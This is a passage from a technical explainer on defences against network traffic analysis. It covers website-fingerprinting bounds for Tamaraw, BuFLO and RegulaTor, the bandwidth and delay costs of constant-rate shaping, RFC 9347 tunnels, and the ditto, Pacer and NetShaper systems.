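A test with existing classifiers cannot rule out that a better one will come along. This is why Cai and colleagues used the ideal attacker, who knows how likely the user is to visit each page, and how likely each page is to produce any particular traffic. When this attacker sees a trace t, meaning the full record of packet sizes, times and directions, the best guess is the page w with the highest value of

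Pr(user visits w) × Pr(w produces t)

If several pages tie, the attacker picks one of them at random. No classifier with the same information can do better on average. This includes future attacks with cleverer features, because features are computed from the trace and identical traces have identical features. If two equally popular pages always produce the same traffic, no attack can identify the right one more than half the time on average.

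Tamaraw sorts pages into groups whose members all produce the same traffic. Suppose n equally popular pages form k groups. A group of s pages receives s/n of the visits, and the attacker guesses right in 1/s of those, so each group adds s/n × 1/s = 1/n to the success rate. The sizes of the groups cancel out, which leaves

average success = k/n

Cai and colleagues loaded 800 popular sites once each and counted the groups. Using one recording per site favours the attacker, who then knows exactly what traffic each site will produce. Random guessing would be right 0.125% of the time.

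| Defence | Extra bytes | Ideal attacker's success | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 130% | 69% | 553 |
| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% | about 332 |
| Tamaraw | 130% | 2.25% | 18 |
| Tamaraw | 199% | 3.4% | about 27 |
| Tamaraw | 687% | 0.4% | about 3 |

At an overhead of 199%, Tamaraw was twelve times as secure as BuFLO. It was slightly more secure at 130%, so extra traffic does not always add protection. This is probably because a faster schedule inserts more dummy packets while the page loads, which spreads the totals over more multiples of L and so creates more groups.

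The limit holds only if packets leave exactly on time and the attacker watches single page loads from a known list. It also depends on the length of the list. If 100 pages fell into 27 groups, the ideal attacker would succeed 27% of the time.

### The least a defence can cost

Cai and colleagues also asked how little bandwidth overhead a defence could have. They considered a much weaker attacker, who sees only the total number of bytes. Any defence that holds back the ideal attacker must also hold back this one, so its overhead can't be lower than the minimum needed against the weaker attacker.

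Pages in a group look alike only if the defence pads them all to the size of the largest, so the amount of padding depends on how it groups them. For example, four pages of 100, 200, 600 and 800 kB add up to 1,700 kB. Padding them as a single group brings the total to 4 × 800 = 3,200 kB. Pairing the two small pages and the two large ones brings it to 200 + 200 + 800 + 800 = 2,000 kB, which is 17.6% more than without padding, but the attacker can then tell which pair a page belongs to and has to guess between two pages.

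| Cheapest grouping | Total sent | Extra bytes | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page alone | 1,700 kB | 0% | 100% |
| 100 and 200 together, 600 alone, 800 alone | 1,800 kB | 5.9% | 75% |
| 100 and 200 together, 600 and 800 together | 2,000 kB | 17.6% | 50% |
| All four together | 3,200 kB | 88.2% | 25% |

The last step is by far the most expensive, because the small pages have to grow to the size of the largest one.

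With 800 pages there are too many groupings to try them all, but the best one can be built up from smaller cases. Put the pages in order of size and let sᵢ be the size of the i-th smallest. Let C(k, i) be the fewest bytes needed to put the i smallest pages into k groups. If the last group holds j pages, they all grow to size sᵢ, so

C(k, i) = min over j of [C(k − 1, i − j) + j × sᵢ]

For the four pages and two groups, j = 1 gives 2,600 kB, j = 2 gives 2,000 kB and j = 3 gives 2,500 kB, which confirms that the even split (j = 2) requires the least data.

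As with BuFLO, a defence can perform well on average and still leave some users unprotected. For pages of 100, 110, 120 and 800 kB, the best division into two groups puts the three small pages together and the large one alone. Padding then adds 2.7% to the data and limits the attacker to a 50% success rate on average, but the attacker can always identify a visit to the large page. If every group must contain at least two pages, the minimum padding rises to 61%. Cai and colleagues calculate limits for both average and per-page protection, but measure the defences by the average.

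BuFLO's overhead of 199% was 1,965 times the theoretical minimum for the same level of protection, which was about 0.1%. Tamaraw's overhead, also 199%, was 31 times the minimum for the protection it gave, which implies a minimum of about 6%. When Tamaraw's overhead was 687%, it was only 6.9 times the minimum, which was about 100%.

Much of this gap is probably unavoidable. The minimum is for a defence that knows the size of every page beforehand and only has to hide size. A shaper that doesn't know these sizes and also hides timing will always have higher overhead.

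### RegulaTor: following the shape of web traffic

Web traffic comes in surges, so a constant-rate shaper delays real data during a surge and sends dummy packets afterwards. Holland and Hopper (2020), in *RegulaTor*, examined recordings of 95 sites over Tor and found that a visit lasted about 28 seconds on average, but the middle half of the packets typically arrived within four seconds. They concluded that shaping traffic into a standard surge could hide the differences between pages with much less overhead than a constant rate.

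RegulaTor works between the user and one of the first Tor relays:

1. After the first ten packets, the relay starts a surge of R packets per second towards the user. The rate then falls, so that after t seconds it is R × Dᵗ.
2. If the waiting packets would take more than T seconds to send at the current rate, the relay starts a new surge.
3. If no data is waiting, the relay sends dummy packets until it has used up a budget, which it draws at random between 0 and N for each page.
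4. The user's computer sends one packet for every U packets it receives. If a packet has waited more than C seconds, it goes out at once.

In the heavier of two versions, R is 277 and D is 0.94, so the rate falls to 149 packets per second after ten seconds and 43 after thirty. T is 3.55 seconds, N is 3,550 packets, U is 3.95 and C is 1.77 seconds.

When uploads are tied to downloads, the uploads reveal almost nothing new. The other savings do leak information. A second surge shows that the page had a backlog, and once the budget runs out, gaps in the real data become visible. *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2023) explains that from then on, the schedule only caps the sending rate.

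Holland and Hopper simulated the heavier version on their recordings. It added 79.7% to the data and 6.6% to the loading time, and it reduced the accuracy of Tik-Tok, then the strongest attack, from 97.0% to 25.4%. Tik-Tok is a neural network trained on the directions and times of packets. Holland and Hopper also ran RegulaTor on the live Tor network with 100 sites, where it added 78.2% to the data and 13.9% to the loading time, about twice the simulated increase. Tik-Tok's accuracy there was only 11.6%, though it had a tenth as many recordings of each site to train on.

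Holland and Hopper chose RegulaTor's settings by searching for those that worked best against Tik-Tok, then used Tik-Tok as their main test. This weakens their evaluation, because a defence tuned against one attack may be much weaker against another.

### What newer attacks achieve

The next table compares the accuracy of the Tik-Tok attack in 2020 with that of the best published attack on each defence, as Khajavi and Wang listed them in 2025. Holland and Hopper measured the overheads. WTF-PAD and FRONT add dummy packets without delaying real ones. WTF-PAD adds them in the gaps between bursts, and FRONT adds them mostly near the start of a page load.

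| Defence | Extra bytes | Extra delay | Tik-Tok (2020) | Best attack (by 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 54.0% | 0% | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| FRONT | 119.0% | 0% | 66.0% | 95.9% |
| RegulaTor | 79.7% | 6.6% | 25.4% | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | 196% | 36.9% | 10.1% | 25.3% |

The newer results in the last column are now better figures to quote than 25.4% for RegulaTor or 10.1% for Tamaraw, although they come from separate experiments whose settings may differ. The 10.1% was already too low in 2020, because an older attack called CUMUL reached 17.0% against Tamaraw in the same test.

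The Robust Fingerprinting attack defeated RegulaTor. It divides time into 44 ms slots and counts the packets in each direction in every slot. Small delays and scattered dummy packets hardly change these counts, but a new surge or lull in traffic does change them.

The neural network LASERBEAK's 25.3% against Tamaraw is consistent with the ideal attacker's limit of 3.4%, because that limit applies to 800 sites and the standard benchmark has only 95. With 27 groups, the formula gives a limit of 28% for 95 sites. Better attacks can therefore raise Tamaraw's figure only up to that limit, whereas RegulaTor has no known limit. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) classes RegulaTor among the defences that turn many different traces into one, but RegulaTor makes traces similar without guaranteeing that any two are identical.

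Tamaraw's delay and data overhead are less certain than the table suggests. Holland and Hopper measured delay only up to the last real packet, which makes it look smaller than in other studies. With the same rates, the same L and the same collection of recordings, Khajavi and Wang found 106% extra data instead of 196%. They divided the total number of dummy packets by the total number of real ones. This may explain the difference, because an average over individual page loads would give more weight to small pages, which need the most padding.

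In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven attacks on a mixture of traffic from WTF-PAD, FRONT and Walkie-Talkie, a defence that pairs up sites and makes their traffic alike. The three best attacks, which all summarise traffic over stretches of time, were about 95% accurate. Attacks that used only the order of packet directions were 32% to 70% accurate. But when they trained the attacks on one day's traffic and tested them on recordings from the following months, the best accuracy was 69%, so a real attacker would have to keep collecting new recordings.

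People also open several pages at once, which mixes the pages' traffic together. In *PrismWF*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to name all the sites in such a mixture. With two tabs open and 100 possible sites, 89.1% of its guesses were right without a defence and 71.6% with RegulaTor. With five tabs, RegulaTor cut its accuracy from 88.0% to 53.3%. Another recent attack, CountMamba, was right only 2.8% of the time against RegulaTor with two tabs, hardly better than the 2% expected from guessing, so a study that relied on CountMamba alone would have judged RegulaTor nearly perfect. Pan and colleagues left out Tamaraw because they considered its overhead too high for deployment.

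In all these tests, the shaper ran on a link that carried the whole page. A typical page loads from several web servers, so a server that shapes its own traffic covers only its part of the page. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) tested a server-side version of Tamaraw and found that protection depended mainly on which servers took part. Shaping only the site's own server gave little protection if the traffic that identified the page came from elsewhere, such as a content delivery network that supplied the images.

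### Lighter rates for familiar pages

The minimum cost is so low partly because it assumes that the defence knows the pages in advance. Khajavi and Wang designed Adaptive Tamaraw to use such knowledge where it exists:

1. Before use, software sorts recordings of each page into recurring patterns, since advertisements and personalised content can make the same page load in several ways.
2. It combines at least k patterns, drawn from different pages, into a group and finds economical sending rates for that group.
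3. Each page load starts at Tamaraw's usual rates. If a classifier recognises the group at a set moment, the shaper switches to the group's own rates.

An observer can see the switch and identify the group from its timing and the new rates about 96% of the time. Khajavi and Wang allow for this and calculate an upper limit on the attacker's success within each group. Their calculation also covers pages that vary from one visit to the next. If 100 recordings look identical after shaping, and 60 come from one page, 30 from another and 10 from a third, the best guess is the first page, which is right 60% of the time. The overall limit is the average of such figures.

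With k = 7 and L = 100, the extra data fell from 158% to 144% and the extra time from 83% to 74%, averaged over many combinations of rates. The limit on the attacker's success rate was about 45%. In tests of four combinations with limits between 35% and 43%, the Robust Fingerprinting attack came within two to five percentage points of the limit, so the calculated limit is not overly cautious.

Smaller groups add less overhead but give weaker protection. With k = 2 and L = 1,000, the extra data fell from 258% to 223% and the extra time from 199% to 135%. But with k = 2 and L = 100, the limit on the attacker was about 75%. Getting it below 17% required k = 30 and L = 1,000, with 248% extra data and 150% extra time.

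The savings also depend heavily on whether the page was in the shaper's training set. If pages may take at most 10% longer to load, ordinary Tamaraw needs 279% extra data, while Adaptive Tamaraw needs 227% for pages in the training set and 277% for other pages.

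## What does a constant rate cost in bandwidth and delay?

The web defences above run for seconds at a time and add most of their extra data to small pages. A link between two offices or data centres can keep its schedule running day and night, and the bandwidth and delay this adds depend mainly on how busy the link is. A quiet link sends mostly dummy packets. As real traffic increases, the link sends fewer dummies, but real packets wait longer for a free slot.

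### The basic trade-off

A shaper that sends d bytes every ρ seconds has a fixed wire rate:

R = d/ρ

If the real traffic averages λ bytes per second, the load is u = λ/R. If real packets fill their slots completely, u is also the share of packets that carry real data. The rest are dummies, so the bandwidth overhead is

(R − λ)/λ = 1/u − 1

*Network Traffic Shaping for Enhancing Privacy in IoT Systems* (2021) uses an equivalent formula and treats the average time a packet spends in the shaper's queue as the second overhead.

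To estimate that time, suppose that full-size packets arrive at random and independently of each other, which statisticians call a Poisson process. A new packet waits ρ/2 on average for the next slot, plus one interval for each packet already in the queue. If the mean wait is W and u/ρ packets arrive per second, the queue holds (u/ρ) × W packets on average. So

W = ρ/2 + ρ × (u/ρ) × W = ρ/2 + uW

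Solving for W gives

W = ρ/(2(1 − u)) = ρu/(2(1 − u)) + ρ/2

Modiano's MIT lecture slides, *M/G/1 Queues*, derive the same result. The first term on the right is the queueing time on an ordinary link of the same speed, which sends each packet as soon as it can. The second is the extra wait for a slot.

The table applies the formulas to 1,500-byte packets sent every 120 microseconds (µs), which makes 100 megabits per second (Mb/s).

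| Load | Bandwidth overhead | Queueing time | Total wait, including the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.06 ms | 0.12 ms |
| 80% | 25% | 0.24 ms | 0.30 ms |
| 95% | 5.3% | 1.14 ms | 1.20 ms |
| 99% | 1.0% | 5.94 ms | 6.00 ms |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% removes most of the overhead and adds less than a millisecond of queueing delay. Raising it to 99% removes only another four percentage points of overhead and makes the queueing delay five times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

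The fixed schedule itself adds only 0.06 ms. Longer waits come from setting the sending rate close to the average traffic rate to save bandwidth. In *Proportional Fair Rate Allocation for Private Shared Networks*, Feghhi, Leith and Karzand (2016) cite a standard result that regular spacing gives the shortest queueing delay for a given average rate. In the model above, random gaps like those of CS-BuFLO would make the mean wait a third longer.

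### Bursts

Real traffic is much less even than the model assumes. If packets arrive in groups of B, each packet also has to wait for the members of its own group that are ahead of it, and the mean wait becomes

W = Bρ/(2(1 − u))

If packets arrive in bursts of B instead of one at a time, the mean wait is B times as long. For traffic made up of 1.5-megabyte files, each file arrives as a burst of 1,000 packets, so at 80% load the mean wait rises from 0.30 ms to 300 ms. The bandwidth overhead is still 25%.

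The operator can avoid this wait by setting the rate for the peak instead of the average, but the shaper then uses the peak bandwidth all the time. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, set a constant-rate shaper to carry the largest segment of any video in their collection, 1.7 MB every five seconds, for each of 1,000 viewers. It sends 2.7 gigabits per second (Gb/s) even when only one person is watching. They compared it with their own system, which measures its queue at fixed intervals, adds random noise to the measurement and sends the resulting number of bytes. The constant-rate shaper had about a thousand times as much overhead for both videos and web pages.

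The comparison somewhat unfairly favours NetShaper, because a constant rate also hides how many people are watching, and NetShaper revealed that number in the main test. When Sabzi and colleagues hid it, NetShaper's overhead rose significantly, though it fell quickly once several viewers were active.

NetShaper's guarantee also weakens as more video is streamed. It limits how much more likely any observed traffic can be under one video than under a similar one. In one configuration, the limit is a factor of 2.7 for five seconds of video but about 7,500 for five minutes. Under a perfect constant rate, the factor is always 1 because the traffic is equally likely whatever the video. In tests by Sabzi and colleagues, NetShaper still defeated both classifiers they tried, even with much less noise than this configuration uses.

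Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, proved that such savings follow a general pattern. Even with the best possible defences, each further change to the traffic removes less leakage, so eliminating leakage completely requires disproportionately large changes. The proof covers only defences that treat each packet independently of earlier ones. It also measures how far a defence shifts features such as packet gaps from their natural values, rather than how much bandwidth the defence uses.

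### Partly filled packets

The formulas also assume that each real packet exactly fills a slot. *RFC 9347* (Hopps, 2023), an internet standard for constant-rate tunnels, calculates what happens when it does not.

The older method puts one real packet into each 1,500-byte tunnel packet and pads the rest. The tunnel's headers leave room for 1,446 bytes, so a 40-byte packet needs 1,406 bytes of padding, an overhead of 3,515% before counting the headers. A 1,500-byte packet has an overhead of 100% because it doesn't fit in one tunnel packet and needs a second.

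The standard instead treats the real traffic as a continuous stream and cuts it wherever a tunnel packet is full. Several small packets can share a tunnel packet, and a large one can continue into the next. As long as data is waiting, the overhead is 4.02% for real packets of any size, because there are 58 bytes of headers for every 1,442 bytes of data. However, losing one tunnel packet can damage several real ones.

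Even a 4% header overhead adds considerable delay on a busy link. With these headers, the 100 Mb/s tunnel can carry only 96.1 Mb/s of real traffic. If that traffic averages 95 Mb/s, the true load is 98.8% and the mean wait is 5.1 ms, compared with 1.2 ms in the table.

### Shaping many users together

A shaper that handles many users' traffic as one stream needs less spare capacity than separate shapers would. Suppose 100 users each send at 1 Mb/s for a tenth of the time, independently. Separate shapers would need 1 Mb/s each, or 100 Mb/s in total, to carry an average of 10 Mb/s, an overhead of 900%. A shared shaper could run at 20 Mb/s, an overhead of 100%, because more than 20 users would be active at once less than 0.1% of the time. For 10,000 such users, 1,100 Mb/s would be enough, an overhead of only 10%. The saving shrinks if users tend to be active at the same time.

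Sharing a shaper reduces delay even when it doesn't reduce overhead. Modiano shows that splitting a link into m separate channels makes the queueing time m times as long. If ten users each had their own 10 Mb/s shaper at 80% load instead of sharing one 100 Mb/s shaper, the interval between packets would rise from 0.12 ms to 1.2 ms, and the mean wait from 0.3 ms to 3 ms. The overhead would be 25% in both cases.

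Feghhi and Leith (2016), in *An Efficient Web Traffic Defence Against Timing-Analysis Attacks*, built a tunnel that uses this effect. Their earlier attack, described in *A Web Traffic Analysis Attack Using Only Timing Information* (2014), had identified web pages more than 90% of the time even when all packets were the same size. The tunnel works as follows:

1. It sends packets in blocks called traces. In most of the tests, a trace was 1,682 packets spread evenly over about 9.6 seconds.
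2. All users' packets go into the same traces, and dummies fill any empty places.
3. If the backlog of real packets grows too large, the tunnel starts another trace alongside those already running. Each trace runs to its end.

When a trace long enough to cover any of 100 popular home pages carried a single page, about 70% of its packets were dummies. That share fell towards zero as more people loaded pages at once. Feghhi and Leith proved that the queue stays bounded as long as the tunnel can run enough traces for the average traffic, so real packets can eventually use the link's full capacity.

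A working prototype was tested by downloading a file of about one gigabyte over TCP. Fewer than 20% of the packets were dummies, an overhead of less than 25%, and the shaper added less than 100 ms of delay. For a steady stream over UDP, a simpler protocol that does not slow down for congestion, the delay reached 275 ms at high load. Short downloads had a larger share of dummy packets and more delay because the tunnel takes time to adjust. In one test, it took about 20 seconds to approach the link's capacity.

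Under a strictly constant rate, the dummy share is 1 − u, so it also falls to zero as the load rises. Feghhi and Leith's tunnel has the advantage that it can send less when there is little real traffic. But an observer can see how many traces are running, and about 20 of the patterns Feghhi and Leith recorded came from only one page each. Two attacks identified 18% and 26% of page loads from 100 sites, assuming that users loaded one page at a time and the attacker knew when each load began and ended.

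An attacker who sends packets through a shared shaper may also be able to detect when another user's packets are in the queue. Feghhi, Leith and Karzand therefore shape each user's traffic separately, which gives up the savings from sharing. Combining traffic is safest when the people and programs behind the shaper trust each other.

### Who pays for the dummies

The overhead percentage can be a poor guide to the cost in money. Suppose a company has its own 10 Gb/s fibre and uses an average of 100 Mb/s. Running the shaper at the full 10 Gb/s gives an overhead of 9,900%, but the dummies only fill capacity that the company has already paid for and would otherwise leave idle. The mean wait in the basic model is only 0.6 µs, so the fastest schedule is also the best one on such a link. The dummies cost more once the company needs the spare capacity for something else.

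On a metered link, the customer pays for every dummy packet. A 100 Mb/s shaper sends 1.08 terabytes a day, regardless of how much of it is real data. At 20% load, 0.86 terabytes of that is dummy traffic. Setting the rate as low as users' tolerance for delay allows therefore saves money. The cost of shaping a training cluster's traffic also depends on whether its link is metered.

Shaping traffic on a shared link can also affect other users. Feghhi, Leith and Karzand describe two users who both shape their traffic on the same link. If the first sends more dummies, the second has less bandwidth and has to send less real data, accept more delay, drop packets or give up some privacy. Leasing a private link would avoid this conflict, but Sabzi and colleagues warn that managing dedicated links may be prohibitively expensive for small users.

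### Congestion control

During a large download, TCP keeps speeding up until packets are lost, so it can fill the shaper's buffer. The delay then depends on the buffer's size instead of the formula. At 100 Mb/s, a full one-megabyte buffer takes 80 ms to empty.

Like BuFLO, a strictly constant-rate tunnel does not slow down for congestion, so Hopps allows this mode only where the user controls the whole path. Elsewhere, the tunnel has to adjust its rate to the packet loss. One suitable formula limits it to X packets per second:

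X = 1 / (T × (√(2p/3) + 12p × √(3p/8) × (1 + 32p²)))

T is the round-trip time in seconds, and p is the rate of loss events per packet sent. With a round-trip time of 50 ms and a loss-event rate of 1%, the limit is about 225 packets per second, or 2.7 Mb/s. To sustain 100 Mb/s with the same round-trip time, the tunnel could have at most about one loss event per 116,000 packets. A shaper on the public internet therefore cannot guarantee any particular rate.

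An observer can see the rate change. Both Hopps and *Pacer* (2019), a shaping system for cloud servers, treat this as harmless because congestion depends on the shaped traffic and other people's traffic, neither of which reveals the user's secrets. Hopps makes an exception for real traffic that affects congestion predictably, and recommends considering a fixed rate in that case.

The choice of protocol for the tunnel matters too. Sabzi and colleagues rejected two simple options:

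- **TCP inside TCP** can cause a "meltdown", in which performance collapses. Both layers try to recover from the same delays and losses, and each makes the other's problem worse.
- **TCP inside plain UDP** can reveal the dummies. If the network loses a real packet, the application's TCP sends it again, but nothing resends a lost dummy.

The gateway instead terminates each application's TCP connection locally and carries the data through the tunnel over QUIC, a newer protocol with its own congestion control. It sends dummy bytes as ordinary QUIC data because the receiver does not acknowledge QUIC's built-in padding, and an observer could notice the missing acknowledgements. Real and dummy bytes then trigger the same acknowledgements, retransmissions and changes in sending rate.

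## Which working networks use constant-rate shaping, and which chose something weaker?

Constant-rate shaping exists as an internet standard and in several working prototypes, but large operators have often chosen weaker protection. *ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and the hosting company OVH regard the private links between their sites as exposed to wiretapping. All three encrypt those links, but encryption leaves packet sizes and timing visible. Tor's developers objected to the overhead of constant-rate designs. Several AI chat companies now hide the size of their packets but not the timing.

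### A standard for constant-rate tunnels

IPsec is a family of standards for encrypting traffic between two gateways, such as those of two offices. The sending gateway wraps each packet in an encrypted outer packet, so an observer between the gateways sees only their addresses. IP Traffic Flow Security, which Hopps set out in RFC 9347, makes all the outer packets the same size and sends them at a constant rate.

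IPsec's older, optional padding puts at most one inner packet into each outer packet, which is very wasteful for small packets. Hopps also calculates how much of a 10 Gb/s Ethernet link is available to real traffic if every inner packet is 40 bytes long. The share is 2.6% with the old padding and outer packets of about 1,500 bytes, and 93.8% under the new standard. On ordinary unencrypted Ethernet it is 47.6%, because Ethernet adds its own framing to every small packet. A shaped tunnel can therefore carry more small packets than an unprotected link, but each packet waits about a microsecond longer for the rest of the outer packet.

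The saving comes from packing and splitting the inner packets. In Hopps's example, packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes travel in four tunnel packets with room for 1,400 bytes each:

| Tunnel packet | Contents | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 750-byte packet and 650 bytes of the second | 0 |
| 2 | The last 100 bytes of the second packet, the 60-byte and 240-byte packets, and the first 1,000 bytes of the large one | 100 |
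| 3 | The next 1,400 bytes of the large packet | 2,000 |
| 4 | The last 600 bytes of the large packet and 800 bytes of padding | 600 |

The offset, which the gateway encrypts along with the data, is the number of bytes before the next inner packet begins. If the network loses tunnel packet 2, the receiver cannot rebuild four of the five inner packets, but it can use the offset to find where to resume. The sender may insert packets of pure padding between two pieces of the same inner packet to stay on schedule when the next piece is not ready.

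A tunnel that follows the standard may not run at a constant rate. The strictly constant mode is only for paths the user controls from end to end. On other paths, the tunnel slows down when the network is congested, and the receiver reports losses at least once per round trip so the sender can adjust. For the constant mode, Hopps recommends a "circuit breaker" that shuts the tunnel down and alerts the operator if heavy losses persist. The standard also permits other variable rates but does not guarantee how much they hide.

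Routers along such a tunnel can signal congestion through two bits in the outer header that IPsec does not protect. Hopps warns that these bits may form a covert channel and recommends leaving the signalling off by default. The gateways also have to agree on the new mode when they set up the connection. If one declines, they set up an ordinary IPsec tunnel, and the gateway that asked for shaping has to delete it if that is unacceptable. A careless configuration could therefore leave traffic encrypted but unshaped.

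strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, part of the documentation for an open-source IPsec program that runs on Linux, describes the mode and its advantage over the older padding. Constant-rate tunnels therefore do not require special research software, though this is no evidence of how many networks run one.

### Shaping inside a switch

An IPsec gateway has to split and reassemble packets. Fast network switches generally cannot do this, because they handle each packet in a fixed series of steps. Meier and colleagues designed ditto to shape traffic on such a switch at 100 Gb/s, without changing the computers behind it.

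ditto sends packets at a fixed rate, but their sizes follow a short repeating pattern, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. This hides as much as a single size would, because the operator fixes the pattern in advance and it repeats whatever the users do. It works as follows:

1. The operator measures the sizes of typical packets and picks a pattern in which each position suits an equal share of them.
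2. When a packet arrives, the switch assigns it to the next larger size in the pattern.
3. Each position has one queue for real packets and another that always contains dummies. When its turn comes, the switch sends a real packet if one is waiting and a dummy if not.
4. The switch pads the packet to the required size and encrypts it.

The choice of pattern affects only the overhead. Suppose a quarter of the packets are 500 bytes long, a quarter are 1,000 and half are 1,500. If the switch pads them all to 1,500 bytes, it adds an average of 375 bytes per packet. With a pattern of 1,000 and 1,500 bytes, the average falls to 125. The four-part pattern above needs no padding, but whenever real packets arrive in a different order, the switch has to delay them and send dummies. Meier and colleagues found that patterns of three to six sizes worked well, and that one pattern stayed efficient for ten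 months of real internet traffic.

The ditto prototype ran on commercial programmable switches and was tested with recorded traffic replayed through a 100 Gb/s link. With real internet traffic, the switch started losing packets when the load exceeded about 60 Gb/s. With packets of equal size, it handled about 90 Gb/s. Downloads, web pages and internet calls running alongside the replayed traffic did not slow significantly until the load reached 70 to 80 Gb/s.

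Most of the lost capacity was due to the switch hardware. The switch could add only 254 bytes of padding per pass, so small packets had to pass through it several times. Padding internet packets to a single size took an average of 1.59 extra passes per packet, compared with 0.23 for a pattern of three sizes. In a simulation of a switch without these limits, one megabyte of buffer was enough for the same internet traffic at loads of up to 90%.

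Whether 60 or 70 Gb/s is enough depends on the operator. Meier and colleagues write that typical private networks run at less than 60% of their capacity. Google and Microsoft fill theirs almost completely, but less than half of their traffic is urgent. ditto could protect the urgent traffic, but the bulk transfers would have to shrink or travel unshaped.

Tests of the prototype found no leak. A neural network that identifies websites did no better than guessing, though it only had to choose among two to nine sites. The gaps between packets looked the same at every load, and an observer with a clock accurate to 3.2 nanoseconds could not have told 92% to 97% of the gaps apart. The design provides more assurance than the website test, because a classifier can't learn anything from a fixed pattern.

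This assurance does not cover an attacker who controls computers at both ends of the link. If the pattern alternates between 500 and 1,500 bytes at 100 packets per second, the link can carry at most 50 large packets a second. An attacker who tries to send that many can use the resulting delays and losses to estimate how many large packets other people are sending. Meier and colleagues suggest that the operator could detect the unusual traffic this requires.

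### Shaping for cloud customers

A gateway at the edge of a data centre does not protect cloud customers from other customers on the same server. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, several of which may run on one server and share its network card. An attacker can rent one of these and measure how its own packets slow down when another customer's traffic competes with them. *Pacer* reports an attack that recognised streamed videos this way with 96% accuracy, without seeing any of the victim's packets.

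Pacer therefore shapes traffic on the server, before it reaches the shared card. One component runs in the hypervisor, the software that divides the server into virtual machines, and sends packets on schedule even when the customer's software is busy. Another runs inside the customer's operating system and gives the hypervisor information about congestion and lost packets that it could not otherwise get.

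Pacer sends traffic only in response to requests, not at one constant rate all the time. A website can divide its content into classes that are not secret and give each class its own schedule. A medical video service, for example, might have one schedule for each picture resolution, because viewers can choose any resolution for any video. When a request arrives, Pacer runs the schedule for that class from start to finish, sending dummy packets where no data is ready.

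Within a class, all responses look alike, but an observer can still learn when users make requests and which class they want. How much that reveals depends on the classes, and *Pacer* leaves the customer to decide which classes are private enough. A class of 64 videos gives good protection if the videos are equally popular, but much less if one receives most of the views. The prototype assumes that the size and timing of users' requests reveal nothing.

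The researchers divided 1,218 videos into 19 groups of at least 64 each, and padding overhead averaged 4x. Videos started almost as quickly as before and did not stutter. For a medical website whose pages were divided into three groups of at least 2,048 each, padding overhead was 142.8%. The server's maximum number of requests per second fell by 14.4%, and responses took 10 to 18 times as long.

The long wait happens because a schedule has to allow for slow responses. In this test, Pacer waited long enough for 99% of responses to be ready before it started sending. When the researchers shortened the wait to cover 80% of responses, responses took three to five times as long as without Pacer, but some requests timed out and peak throughput fell by about 30%.

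To test security, the researchers trained a neural network to tell apart four videos from the same group. It was more than 99% accurate on unprotected traffic and no better than guessing on traffic shaped by Pacer.

### A weaker guarantee with a number attached

NetShaper, the system that Sabzi and colleagues compared with a constant rate in the previous section, accepts some leakage but limits it by differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the probability of any observation can change when the secret data changes slightly. For two similar streams of traffic, A and B, and any set of outputs that an observer might see, NetShaper guarantees that

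P(output | A) ≤ e^ε × P(output | B) + δ

ε (epsilon) is the limit on privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small probability that the loss exceeds it. If both are zero, each output is as likely from one stream as from the other, as with a perfect constant rate. If ε is 1, and ignoring δ, an output can be at most 2.7 times as likely from one stream as from the other. An observer who at first thinks the two streams equally likely can then become at most 73% sure of the right one.

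The guarantee depends on what counts as similar. For video, Sabzi and colleagues treat two streams as similar if they differ by at most 2.5 megabytes in any five seconds, which covers 99% of the differences in their collection. The noise that NetShaper adds to each measurement of its queue has a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is the permitted difference and ε and δ apply to that single measurement. Doubling the permitted difference doubles the noise, and so does halving ε. If the noise is positive, NetShaper sends dummy data. If it is negative, some real data has to wait. The guarantee also requires the queue to forget old data, so NetShaper drops anything that has waited longer than the five-second window.

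An observer may still learn several things:

- **How long someone watches makes a difference.** The guarantee weakens with every measurement, as the previous section noted. With ε = 1 for five seconds, the total reaches 38.8 after an hour. Even after five minutes, when it is 8.9, an observer could in principle become more than 99.9% sure which of two similar videos is playing.
- **Very different streams are easier to tell apart.** If two streams differ by three times the permitted amount, the privacy loss per measurement is three times as large.
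- **The number of active streams is visible** unless the operator accepts the extra overhead mentioned in the previous section.
- **The kind of application may be visible.** Sabzi and colleagues set out to hide what people watch or read, and did not try to hide whether they are watching videos or reading web pages.

A meaningful guarantee requires a lot of noise. Keeping ε at 1 over four measurements takes noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, about ten times the size of the largest five-second video segment. A standard deviation of less than 0.3 megabytes is enough for ε = 200, but the limit is then a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is effectively no limit.

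Weak settings nevertheless stopped the attacks tested. Without shaping, the better of two neural networks identified more than 99% of streams from 40 videos, but it failed against NetShaper at values of ε up to about 1,000. Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge a huge gap between such values and those that give a meaningful guarantee. An operator who uses the low-overhead settings therefore relies on the failure of existing attacks, much as a user of RegulaTor does.

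NetShaper's gateway could handle traffic at about 88% of a 10 Gb/s link's capacity. Small web responses took an average of 30 ms when the gateway measured the queue every 10 ms, and 77 ms when it measured every 100 ms. NetShaper's bandwidth overhead fell below Pacer's only with at least 11 simultaneous video streams or more than 40 web connections. However, NetShaper shaped traffic in both directions, and Pacer left users' requests unshaped in this comparison.

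### Tor's objections

Tor exists to protect people from network observers, and its developers discussed constant-rate shaping on their mailing list in January 2015. They already had Basket, an experimental "pluggable transport", an add-on that changes how the traffic between a user and the first Tor relay looks. Basket included a version of CS-BuFLO, which adjusts its rate to the website and the network.

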